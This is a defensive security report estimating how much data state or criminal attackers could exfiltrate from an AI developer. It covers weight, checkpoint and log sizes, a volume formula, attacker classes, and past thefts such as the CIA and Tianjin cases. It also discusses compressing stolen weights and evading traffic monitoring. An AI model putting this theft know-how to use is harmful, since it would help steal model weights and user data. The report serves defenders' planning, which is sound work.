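# How much data could be stolen from an AI lab: estimating bulk exfiltration by states and criminals

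## What is being estimated, and the terms it needs

This report estimates how much data a state intelligence service or criminal group could copy out of a well-secured AI developer after breaking in and before being stopped. Companies that develop advanced AI hold data that others would pay or spy for, including trained models, saved states of models still in training, records of what users and staff did, source code, and research notes. Exfiltration is copying such data out of an organisation's control without permission, and bulk exfiltration is doing so at the scale of gigabytes or terabytes. Both state intelligence services and criminal groups do this.

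How much data could be stolen from an AI lab depends heavily on the attacker, the data, the route out and the defences, so no single number covers every case. A gang that has one contractor's password for an afternoon may steal tens of gigabytes. A foreign intelligence service that has spent three months inside a storage system with a fast connection could, in theory, take thousands of times as much. The same service might get very little from a network with a very slow outgoing connection.

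Volume is also a poor guide to harm. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, point out that some of the most important ideas behind AI models are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Measuring volume helps with large assets, whose size makes them harder to steal, but not with leaks like these.

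### Bits, bytes and link speeds

Storage sizes are measured in bytes and connection speeds in bits per second. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a byte is eight bits, so mixing them up throws an estimate off by a factor of eight. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes, a terabyte (TB) is a thousand gigabytes and a petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes. Some software counts in steps of 1,024 instead of 1,000, which makes its terabyte about 10 per cent larger, but estimates of theft are too rough for that to matter.

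A connection of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) moves a billion bits, or 0.125 GB, every second. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, it carries 10,800 GB, or 10.8 TB. The daily total is proportional to the speed, and a megabit (Mbit) is a thousandth of a gigabit.

| Sustained speed | In an hour | In a day | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 4.5 GB | 108 GB | 3.24 TB |
| 100 Mbit/s | 45 GB | 1.08 TB | 32.4 TB |
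| 1 Gbit/s | 450 GB | 10.8 TB | 324 TB |
| 10 Gbit/s | 4.5 TB | 108 TB | 3.24 PB |

These figures are upper limits. Legitimate traffic shares the link, transfer protocols use some of its capacity, and the machine at either end may be slower than the link.

### What there is to take

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) singled them out for protection because they condense all the computing, data and research that went into training. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), and their files run to terabytes. Anyone who has the weights, suitable chips and the model's architecture, meaning the fixed plan by which the numbers combine, can run the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. RAND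 did not regard getting either the chips or the architecture as much of an obstacle. The architecture is far less information than the weights, more people need to know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run. Developers save one at intervals so that they can resume the run after a hardware failure. It must hold the weights and usually also the running statistics that the training method keeps for each weight, so it is usually several times the size of the weights alone. A long run can leave many checkpoints behind.

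Logs are stored records of what users, staff and models did, including people's prompts and the model's outputs and reasoning text. The volume stolen has to be interpreted differently for logs than for weights, because a thief with a tenth of the logs has a tenth of the conversations, while a tenth of a weights file does not provide a tenth of a working model.

An inference server holds a model's weights and runs the model to answer requests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the weights must be decrypted for this, because the arithmetic needs direct access to their values and methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical at this scale. Special hardware can isolate the decrypted weights even from the server's own operating system, but they must still be on the server, so every site that serves a model holds a copy worth stealing.

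### Where the data sits

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, divides an AI data centre into four zones, using a plan adapted from supercomputing. The computing zone contains the chips that train and run models. The storage zone keeps the datasets and whatever the computing zone produces. The access zone connects the centre to outside networks, including the internet, and checks who is logging in. The management zone, as described in the original supercomputing plan, contains the machines administrators use to configure everything else. Guo and Tomlinson note that the storage systems often pull in data from external ones and may share models with outside parties, so large flows across the outer boundary are normal. A defender looking for stolen data in the outgoing traffic has to distinguish it from these normal transfers.

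A developer's network extends beyond one data centre, and its parts differ in what they hold and how openly they connect to the outside world. The training cluster, the group of linked machines that train a model, holds the checkpoints, the newest weights and the training data. It serves no customers, so the developer can isolate it more strictly than the systems that do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new controls that separate riskier research jobs from the internet. They are meant to ensure that compromising a single job or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

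The inference cluster is harder to isolate because customers must be able to reach it at all hours. It holds finished weights, and prompts and answers pass through it constantly.

The office network typically holds code, documents and messages, spread over many staff devices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that this material is hard to centralise because researchers need it to do their work. The office network has also held weights. In 2025 some developers still kept copies on researchers' own laptops, according to Thiergart's conference talk *Security* (2025), though Thiergart expected them to move into the data centres.

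Much of this runs on hardware that other companies own. McKay reported in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* that OpenAI built its research supercomputers on Microsoft's Azure cloud. By 2026 OpenAI was also bringing in other chip suppliers on a large scale, with Google Cloud as a main partner, according to the software company ZenML's summary of a talk by two OpenAI engineers. Contractors and vendors may also hold logs, code or documents on their own systems, where the developer's defences do not apply.

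The strictest designs confine weights to a smaller area. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by an industry task force, places them in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building. The enclaves are part of a wider research network that has no connection to the outside. Offices can join the wider network over encrypted links. Each enclave has a physical limit on how fast data can leave, and anything too big for that limit must travel on encrypted storage media.

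### The formula

Three quantities are enough for a first estimate of the loss:

volume stolen = the smaller of A and r × t

The reachable data, A, is everything the intruder's stolen access allows them to read. It is usually far less than the developer owns, since one engineer's account opens only some storage systems. The usable rate, r, is the share of an outgoing connection that the intruder can use for stolen data. The time to cut-off, t, is how long copying continues before someone notices and stops it. The loss is the smaller of A and the amount of data the intruder can send at rate r in time t.

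For example, an intruder might have a stolen account that can read 6 TB of files (A) and be able to use 200 Mbit/s of the outgoing line (r). A line carries 10.8 TB a day at 1 Gbit/s, so it carries 2.16 TB a day at 200 Mbit/s. If the security team cuts the connection after two days (t), r × t is 4.32 TB. This is less than A, so the loss is 4.32 TB. If the team took five days, the line could carry 10.8 TB, but the loss would be 6 TB because the account can't read more than that.

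Dividing A by r gives the time it takes to steal everything reachable, about 2.8 days in this case. If a team expects to take longer than that to stop the theft, acting a day sooner reduces the loss only if it brings the total under 2.8 days. The team would do better to narrow what each account can read or to lower the rate. An enforced ceiling of 20 Mbit/s on outgoing traffic would have limited the five-day loss to 1.08 TB.

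The time to cut-off, t, is easy to confuse with dwell time, the period between an intruder's entry and their discovery, which incident reports quote far more often. An intruder may spend weeks exploring the network and only hours copying, or may copy a little every day from the start. Using dwell time for t will often overstate the loss.

The rate r and the time t are also not independent. In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. It explained that these limits make a model's size an advantage to the defender, because a thief who tries to take the weights quickly produces unusual traffic, which security systems can detect and block. Multiplying the fastest conceivable rate by the longest conceivable time therefore gives a figure that few real intruders could reach.

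The formula separates the three things an investigator would have to find out, even though real cases are more complicated. When the rate varies from hour to hour, r × t becomes a sum over the hours. An intruder may use several routes at once, and A can grow as they gain access to more accounts. A disk carried out of the building has a capacity but no meaningful rate.

### Getting in, and how much can leave

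Most writing on the security of AI developers is about whether an attacker can get in and reach the data. A volume estimate assumes the attacker has done so and covers how much data then leaves. A network might have a one-in-a-hundred chance of a serious intrusion in a given year and still lose 10 TB when it happens, while a network that intruders enter often may lose little each time. Some defences limit only the amount taken. For example, Thiergart and colleagues propose a bandwidth limit to keep the weights from leaving "even if other security measures fail".

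The common terms for attackers and defences come from work on the first question. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack a system can withstand. RAND also recommends measures for each level, but they are not part of the definitions.

| Class | Effort it compares to, at most | Who it includes | Matching security level |
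|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: can likely thwart most opportunistic professional efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists; also insiders | SL3: can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
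| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

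Criminal groups fall mainly in OC2 and OC3, and states in OC4 and OC5. The classes describe operations rather than organisations. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for a handful of targets, so "a state attacker" will usually mean OC4. The security levels are also worded more weakly towards the top, where RAND says only that a system could plausibly be claimed to stop the attacks.

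RAND's OC3 class includes both insiders and outside crime syndicates because defending against them costs about the same, but their values in the formula differ considerably. A senior researcher starts with a large A and needs no break-in, while a syndicate starts with no access and has to build it up. An attacker's class does not fix A, r or t. More capable attackers tend to reach more data and stay unnoticed for longer, but a bigger budget does not increase the victim's outgoing bandwidth.

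A developer's security level can also differ between kinds of data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its research ideas at level 2. An estimate has to use the level of the data in question, because a developer that secures its weights well may not do the same for its logs.

AI companies do not publish their security levels, so their actual levels are uncertain. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well below. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could now build an SL5 site with proven technology, if the site only runs finished models and has fixed software and very limited connections. A developer that trains models and serves the public from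 the same network is far from that setup.

Nevo, a co-author of both the 2024 report and the 2026 study of research ideas, expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). If that is right, the 2024 budgets and headcounts in the table overstate the money and people each class of attack now needs, and a criminal group may be able to carry out attacks that once required a state.

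## How large the weights, checkpoints and logs are

An intruder can steal no more than the data they can reach, A, so an estimate begins with the size of the files they might reach. Simple arithmetic gives good approximations for weights and checkpoints and a much rougher one for logs.

### Weights

Developers state a model's size as its number of parameters, which for this purpose is another word for its weights. A computer stores each parameter in a certain number of bits, so:

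file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Mistral Large 4, for example, has a trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At 16 bits each, a common precision for trained models, they take up 2 TB. They take up 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Storing the parameters in fewer bits, called quantisation, rounds them more coarsely, which makes the model cheaper to run and usually a little worse.

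Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide a check on the formula. The programmer Simon Willison records the file sizes of new releases on his blog. His *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025) gives 958.52 GB for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and his *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives 1.56 TB for its much larger successor. Unsloth, which publishes shrunken versions of open models, lists the original sizes of two more in *Kimi K2.6* and *Qwen3.8*. The last column shows each file's size divided by the model's parameter count.

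| Model | Parameters | Full file | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 0.96 TB | about 7.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 0.61 TB | about 4.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | about 4.5 |
| Qwen3.8 (largest open version) | 2.4 trillion | 4.9 TB | about 16.3 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to file size. Qwen3.8 has fewer parameters than Kimi K3, but its file is three times as large because it stores every parameter at 16 bits. Kimi K2.6 has as many parameters as Kimi K2 but takes up a third less space, because Moonshot stores most parameters in the newer Kimi models at 4 bits. It stores the rest at 16 bits, so Kimi K3 is somewhat larger than the 1.4 TB that the formula gives at 4 bits.

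Developers often also quote a smaller number, the active parameters, which are those a model uses to produce any one token (a word or piece of a word). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion per token. Different tokens use different parameters, so the file has to hold all 2.8 trillion, and an estimate of its size should use the total.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading models. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic gave a range from hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, and Anthropic knows the size of its own models. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB, for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's parameter count, and the model dates from 2023.

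Open models offer some indirect evidence of how large closed models are. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* placed Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks in mid-2026. The closed models could still be much larger or smaller, since models of similar ability can differ a lot in size. Three trillion parameters is a reasonable working figure for a leading closed model, which gives 1.5 TB at 4 bits per parameter and 6 TB at 16. Ten trillion can serve as a high case, but no published evidence supports it.

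### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is larger than the weights alone, by an amount that depends on the running statistics saved with them. Adam, the standard optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training), keeps two running averages for every weight. Developers usually store the weight and both averages at 32 bits (4 bytes) each, which makes 12 bytes per weight. A separate 16-bit copy of the weight and its latest correction, also saved at 16 bits, add 2 bytes each, bringing the total to 16.

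A trillion-parameter model therefore has a checkpoint of 12 to 16 TB, six to eight times the size of its weights at 16 bits.

| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 16 bits | One checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.5 TB | 1 TB | 2 TB | 12–16 TB |
| 3 trillion | 1.5 TB | 3 TB | 6 TB | 36–48 TB |
| 10 trillion | 5 TB | 10 TB | 20 TB | 120–160 TB |

Other training methods store fewer bytes per weight. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with an optimiser called Muon, as Willison noted, which keeps one running average for most weights instead of two. At 32 bits each, the weight and its average take 8 bytes. Keeping Adam's two averages at 16 bits would also bring the total to 8 bytes. Someone who doesn't know the developer's method could estimate 12 to 16 bytes per weight and use 8 as the low case.

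A developer that saved a 14 TB checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model every day for 90 days and deleted none of them would have 1.26 PB in storage. Copying all of it over a 1 Gbit/s line would take almost four months. Few thieves would want every checkpoint, since the last one usually contains the best version of the model and the earlier ones mainly show how it developed.

### Logs

The size of a day's logs depends on how much text passes through the service and how much of it the developer keeps. A token of English averages about four characters, or 4 bytes, so a trillion tokens take up about 4 TB as plain text.

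Few traffic figures are published. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, handled 6 billion tokens a minute. That is 8.64 trillion tokens a day, or about 35 TB of text, not counting ChatGPT. Traffic has probably grown a good deal since then.

In a second estimate, Brown and colleagues assumed that a text service has 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of 500 words. At 3 KB a page, that comes to 3 TB a day. This counts only the text users receive, not the long documents and code that people now send to models or the reasoning text that models produce before answering.

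The logs may hold much less text than the model processes. In a long conversation, the software usually resends all the earlier messages with each new one, so the model processes the same text many times, while the log may store it once. Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer keeps none of their text. However, every record also includes details such as the time and the account, which make the logs larger.

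Ordinary lossless compression typically shrinks text to between a third and a fifth of its size, which would turn 35 TB into 7 to 12 TB and 3 TB into 0.6 to 1 TB. A day of compressed text logs at a large developer might therefore take up about 0.6 to 12 TB. This range is much wider than the one for weights, and a developer's own storage records would be far better than either estimate.

Logs that include images, audio or video would be much larger than logs of text alone. Brown and colleagues put a generated image at 1.5 MB, the same as 50 days of text for their average user. Half an hour of speech takes up about 29 MB, and half an hour of video more than 1 GB. If 100 million people each made one image a day and the developer kept them all, the images would add 150 TB a day. The media files are already compressed, so compressing them again saves very little space. Anyone estimating the size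 of the logs should check whether they include media before using a text-only figure.

Training text falls in the same range. Brown and colleagues give 7 trillion tokens, or 28 TB, for Qwen2, an older open model family from Alibaba. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo repeated a rumour of more than 10 TB for GPT-4. Much training text comes from the public web, so a thief would gain less from it than from logs of the same size.

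These sizes help show what "tens of terabytes" could contain. Thirty terabytes would hold five copies of a three-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, or twenty at 4 bits. It would hold two checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model, but less than one of a three-trillion-parameter model trained in the standard way. It would hold three or four days of compressed text logs at the higher estimate of traffic, or a month or more at the lower one. A thief gains nothing from a second copy of the same weights, so a theft of 30 TB from a developer of this size would probably include checkpoints, logs or several different models.

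### How much smaller a stolen copy can be

The volume that leaves the network can be well below the size of the files on disk. A thief who only wants to run a model can leave out a checkpoint's running averages and take just the weights at 16 bits, which cuts 12 to 16 TB to 2 TB. Ordinary compression software shrinks weights much less than text because their data is almost random. Larger savings require quantisation, which damages the model.

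The best evidence at full scale comes from people who shrink open models to run them on cheaper hardware. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* compares shrunken versions with the 1.56 TB original by how often both choose the same next token. An 861 GB version agreed with the original about 90 per cent of the time, and a 594 GB version about 79 per cent. Unsloth ran these tests on its own product. It also tested someone else's 619 GB version, which scored about 21 times worse than Unsloth's 594 GB version on a standard measure of text prediction, so files of similar size can differ greatly in quality.

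A shrunken model can also agree with the original on single tokens and still be seriously damaged. Unsloth's *Dynamic 3.0 GGUFs* warns that the most heavily shrunken models, at around 1 bit per parameter, keep their general knowledge but cannot reliably operate other software, and may fail to call a tool or call it endlessly. Much of a current model's value lies in long tasks that involve operating other software. The smallest version of Qwen3.8 takes up 397 GB, 92 per cent less than the original, but Unsloth published it before finishing the quality tests on the new storage formats it uses.

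Brown and colleagues studied how much further a thief might compress a model than a company serving it to users would. The company needs the compressed model to work straight away, but a thief could accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with more training. They compressed two small Qwen2 models, gave each a limited amount of extra training and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

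| Bits per parameter | Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) | Qwen2-7B (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 56.5 | 70.5 |
| 3.01 | – | 65.5 |
| 2.26 | – | 61.2 |
| 2.03 | 55.5 | – |
| about 1.5 | – | 48.5 |
| 1.15 | 54.9 | – |
| 0.58 | 48.4 | – |

At 1.15 bits, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points on the exam, although its file was about 14 times smaller than the original (Brown and colleagues round this up to 16). The extra training alone can't explain this result, because a model that began with random weights and received the same training scored 25.6, no better than guessing. But the exam score seems to understate the damage. The compressed model's error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69 on a logarithmic scale, so it gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average.

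The larger model lost 22 points at about 1.5 bits. Part of the difference may come from the repair, since Brown and colleagues trained the larger model on 50 million tokens and the smaller one on a billion. A thief with plenty of computing power could do more training than either model received. Brown and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and a leading model is hundreds of times larger. MMLU also tests general knowledge, which Unsloth's most heavily shrunken models retain, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model handles coding or long tasks.

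Brown and colleagues' most alarming figure is a 160-fold reduction in the size of Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. That would leave 0.1 bits per parameter, and at that rate a trillion-parameter model would fit into 12.5 GB. They based the figure only on how closely the rebuilt weights matched the originals. They lacked the resources to evaluate the compressed model fully, so their work doesn't show whether it could still answer a question. The result is a reason to test large models properly, but it can't yet support an estimate of how little data a thief would have to take.

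Developers have no strong way to prevent compression. When Brown and colleagues trained a small model to be harder to compress, its compressed size rose by only 3 to 10 per cent.

Estimates of compression should use bits per parameter rather than a ratio, because a ratio depends on the size of the starting file. The 861 GB version of Kimi K3 is 6.5 times smaller than a 16-bit copy would be, but only 1.8 times smaller than the file Moonshot released. A claim that thieves can shrink weights "sixteenfold" makes no sense for a file already stored at 4 bits per parameter.

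The most defensible estimate is 4 bits per parameter, or 0.5 TB per trillion parameters, a fourfold reduction from 16 bits. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work at 4-bit precision, according to the model description reproduced in *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* by QuantTrio, a publisher of shrunken models. Brown and colleagues also cite earlier research that kept quality high at the same fourfold reduction. A cautious defender could plan for 2.5 bits, or about 0.3 TB per trillion, though the stolen model would be noticeably worse. QuantTrio has a version of Kimi K3 near this level, at about 965 GB, but claims no formal quality benchmark for it. Estimates near 1 bit are suitable only for stress tests.

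| Assumption | Bits per parameter | Three-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 16 | 6 TB |
| Main estimate | 4 | 1.5 TB |
| Cautious | 2.5 | 0.9 TB |
| Stress test | 1.15 | 0.4 TB |

The thief may not have to compress the weights. Brown and colleagues note that developers commonly serve models at half or a quarter of their 16-bit size, so an inference server may already hold a 4-bit copy. Compressing the weights below 4 bits would take computing time inside the developer's network, where someone might notice it. Brown and colleagues did not include this computation in their calculations.

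### Value per byte

A thief may need only a small fraction of a lab's logs. A spy interested in one company might want only that company's conversations, perhaps a few megabytes out of many terabytes. A rival could train its own model on stolen reasoning text from the logs (distillation), and a billion tokens of that text take up only 4 GB.

Research notes and code are smaller still. At 3 kilobytes a page, a thousand pages of notes take up 3 MB. A million lines of code, at around 40 characters a line, take up 40 MB before compression. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, a gain of roughly threefold a year. A competitor that stole notes and code containing a full year of such improvements, and knew how to use them, could in principle train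 an equally good model with about a third of the computing.

The two kinds of theft also overlap, because the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. But someone who wants only the methods doesn't need to move terabytes. Over a connection limited to 10 Mbit/s, transferring Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take more than 14 days, while the thousand pages of notes would take less than three seconds.

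## How much has been taken in known thefts, and how sure the figures are

US officials have put several thefts from government networks at around 10 terabytes or more. Criminals and anonymous sellers have claimed thefts a hundred or even a thousand times as large. The table lists cases from outside the AI industry and the basis for each figure. None of the figures is based on a published record of the victim's outgoing traffic or on a court's finding.

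| Theft | Volume | Duration | Kind of actor | How the volume is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Rain, early 2000s | Up to 10 TB | Not stated | Suspected state | US officials' estimate |
| Pentagon's unclassified network, by 2006 | 10–20 TB | Not stated | State (China) | A US general's public statement |
| Attacks on US networks, 2007 | Up to 10 TB | Not stated | Suspected state | US officials' estimate |
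| Harold Martin, late 1990s to 2016 | Part of about 50 TB | Nearly 20 years | Insider | Investigators' estimate of everything on the seized devices |
| CIA, 2016 | 180 GB–34 TB | Unknown | Insider | Victim's assessment, without activity records |
| Telus Digital, 2026 | 700 TB–1 PB | Months | Criminal group | Thieves' claim; journalists saw samples |
| Tianjin supercomputing centre, 2026 | Over 10 PB | About six months | Unknown seller | Seller's claim; researchers saw a few gigabytes |

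### Early thefts from US defence networks

In August 2006, Major General William Lord of the US Air Force told a conference that China had downloaded "10 to 20 terabytes of data" from NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, according to Route Fifty's *Chinese seek military ID info* (2006). The press had reported rumours of large intrusions since 2005, but the China specialist Mulvenon later testified to a US congressional commission that officials first acknowledged stolen data in August 2006. Mulvenon gave the volume as "up to 20 terabytes", omitting the lower end of Lord's range.

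US officials later estimated that two other sets of attacks had each taken up to 10 TB, according to Michigan Public's *Cyber Insecurity* (2010). One was Titan Rain, the American name for a series of intrusions into defence networks in the early 2000s, and the other took place in 2007. Titan Rain may overlap with the losses Lord described, so adding the figures together could count the same data twice.

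The officials did not explain how they reached these numbers. The numbers are plausible, because taking 20 TB over a year needs an average of only about 5 Mbit/s, which would be hard to notice in the traffic of a large military network. But a plausible rate does not confirm the volume, and all three figures remain official estimates that nobody outside government can check.

### The CIA's loss in 2016

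In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had the CIA's hacking tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen "at least 180 gigabytes to as much as 34 terabytes" of data in spring 2016. The top of that range is about 190 times the bottom.

The range is so wide because the agency had kept too few records. The data came from a network where the agency's own hackers developed software. It had no monitoring of what each user opened and copied, and no robust auditing of its servers. Users shared administrators' passwords and could read old data indefinitely, and there were no effective controls on removable storage. The network nonetheless met all the agency's requirements at the time. The task force called its conclusions about the scope and timing of the loss "educated assumptions".

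The task force could examine the reachable data, A, but had no record of the rate r or the time t. Assuming a typical copying speed would not have narrowed the range much, because copying 180 GB at 1 Gbit/s takes 24 minutes and copying 34 TB takes a little over three days, while the agency did not discover the loss for about a year.

The task force also drew some evidence from the files WikiLeaks published, which came from two parts of the network: a store of source code called Stash and a collaboration platform called Confluence. It judged that WikiLeaks had everything in both. It judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of the tools, even though WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of its archive. Gold was better protected than the rest, and WikiLeaks had published material from Stash when Gold contained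 newer versions that were easier to use. The task force added that Gold's size, several terabytes, "made it harder to export".

This is rare official support for the idea that large files are harder to steal, but it is weak. Better protection alone could explain why WikiLeaks did not get Gold. The judgement also covers only what WikiLeaks had, and the employee could have copied files without passing them on.

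An AI developer with equally poor records would not know whether it had lost its best model or only a fragment of it. The lower figure, 180 GB, is about an eighth of the size of a three-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, while the upper figure, 34 TB, is more than 20 times the model's size.

### Harold Martin and the 50 terabytes

Harold Martin, a contractor to US government agencies including the National Security Agency, took classified material home for nearly 20 years. The 50 TB figure usually cited for the case comes from *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016), in which prosecutors argued for keeping Martin in custody before trial. Investigators had seized dozens of computers and storage devices that held, "conservatively, fifty terabytes of information".

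That was the storage space in use on everything they seized, so it would include any personal files, software and duplicate copies. Prosecutors expected much of the material to be national defence information, but the authorities had not yet established where it came from or how secret it was.

On the day of the filing, Reuters' *NSA Contractor Accused of Stealing Classified Data Will Face Espionage Charges* (2016) gave the amount of stolen data as at least 50 TB, without distinguishing between data seized and data stolen. When a judge sentenced Martin in 2019, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* described "a vast quantity" of classified information and gave no volume. Officials never found proof that Martin had shared the information with anyone, according to Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft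 of classified U.S. data* (2019).

Fifty terabytes is therefore a rough ceiling on the stolen files in the seized devices. It leaves out anything Martin kept elsewhere, and prosecutors had evidence of remote storage accounts. Even if all 50 TB was stolen, the average over 20 years is only 2.5 TB a year, which fits on a single hard drive, so an insider with that much time doesn't need a fast connection.

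### The claim of 10 petabytes from Tianjin

On 4 February 2026 a seller on a criminal forum offered more than 10 PB of data from China's National Supercomputing Center, according to SpyCloud's *February Cybercrime Update* (2026). Screenshots in the samples pointed to the centre's site in Tianjin, which runs large computations for universities, companies and the defence industry. In April, Yee's CNN article *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* described the alleged theft as potentially the largest known theft of data from China. Of the cases in the table, this one most resembles a theft from an AI training cluster, because the victim is a large computing site with fast connections and very large data stores.

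The supposed hacker, who used the name FlamingChina, said that copying the data took about six months. Copying ten petabytes in that time would require an average rate of about 5 Gbit/s. That is 55 TB a day, more than all the data on Martin's seized devices.

A supercomputing centre could well have a connection that fast, so the rate does not rule the claim out. Whether anyone would notice the theft depends on the centre's normal traffic. The centre advertises that it runs more than 20,000 computing tasks a day, according to Fliegerfaust's *Tianjin supercomputer breach* (2026), an article on an aviation news site. If customers downloaded an average of 2.7 GB of results per task, their traffic would come to about 55 TB a day, the same as the theft, which would then have doubled the centre's total traffic for half a year.

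FlamingChina said a botnet, a network of machines under the hacker's control, had taken the data out in pieces. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne told CNN that defenders are less likely to notice small amounts going to many places than a large amount going to one. Splitting up the data would help against a system that examines each connection separately, but anyone who added up the centre's outgoing traffic would still find an extra 5 Gbit/s.

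The samples are the best evidence that somebody got in. They included technical manuals, simulations of weapons hitting targets, and a test report marked secret for ten years. Cary considered them "exactly what I would expect to see" from such a centre. In *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, Marc Hofer, the security researcher who writes the NetAskari blog, also judged the shared files genuine, though he had not examined all of them and did not claim expertise in weapons.

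The samples, which came to a few gigabytes, are much weaker evidence of the total. If they amounted to 5 GB, they were one part in two million of the claimed 10 PB, and a thief could have copied them in 40 seconds over a 1 Gbit/s connection. Hofer thought the seller might have taken only some of the data and exaggerated the amount to raise the price. Hofer added that 10 PB might be most of what the centre stored, in which case the thief would have needed access to nearly all of its customers' files.

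Later evidence did not settle the question. FlamingChina showed Hofer a screenshot of a storage system that held about the claimed amount. Screenshots are easy to fake, and NetAskari, in *NSCC hack*, did not treat this one as proof, despite leaning towards thinking the operation was real. FlamingChina also claimed that it still had access to the centre and could download damaged pieces again, but by then the data had been on public sale for seven weeks, and a victim would normally have closed the intruder's way in.

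Storage is another difficulty. The malware archivist Vx-underground, quoted in PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026), estimated that storing 10 PB would cost between $43,000 and $150,000 a month, depending on how quickly the owner needed access. The asking price for the whole set was in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, so if the data sold slowly, storage could cost the seller more than the sale earned. These costs assume rented storage, but FlamingChina claimed to keep the data on the botnet. That would require 10,000 machines with a free terabyte each, and more if the thief kept spare copies in case machines went offline.

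Sceptics have also pointed to the inconsistent prices. SpyCloud reported an asking price of 10 Monero, a cryptocurrency, and converted this to about $320, while NetAskari reported $3,000 just to see the list of files. Part of the difference looks like a conversion error, since if one Monero was worth about $320, ten were worth about $3,200, close to NetAskari's figure. The two accounts still differ on what the money would buy.

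Fliegerfaust found no published list of files, no record of network traffic and no notice of a breach on the centre's website as of 10 April. Chinese authorities had not confirmed or denied the theft. The articles on the case add little independent confirmation, because CNN, SpyCloud and NetAskari all looked at samples released by the seller, and the account of how the theft happened came from one anonymous contact.

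An intrusion of some kind seems likely, but the 10 PB figure is unsupported. A much smaller theft, averaging 100 Mbit/s for six months, would still have taken about 200 TB, several times any of the government estimates in the table. The case is reasonable evidence that an outsider can reach sensitive files at a major computing centre, but it should not set the upper end of an estimate.

### How to test a claimed volume

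Claimed volumes usually come from people with a reason to prefer a high or low number. Extortionists and sellers gain from a high figure, while victims with customers and shareholders gain from a low one or from giving none. Officials are not neutral either. Prosecutors cited the 50 TB while arguing that Martin was dangerous, and Lord was speaking to Air Force staff about threats to their networks. The CIA figure deserves more trust in this respect because the task force gave it to the agency's own leaders in a report highly critical of the agency.

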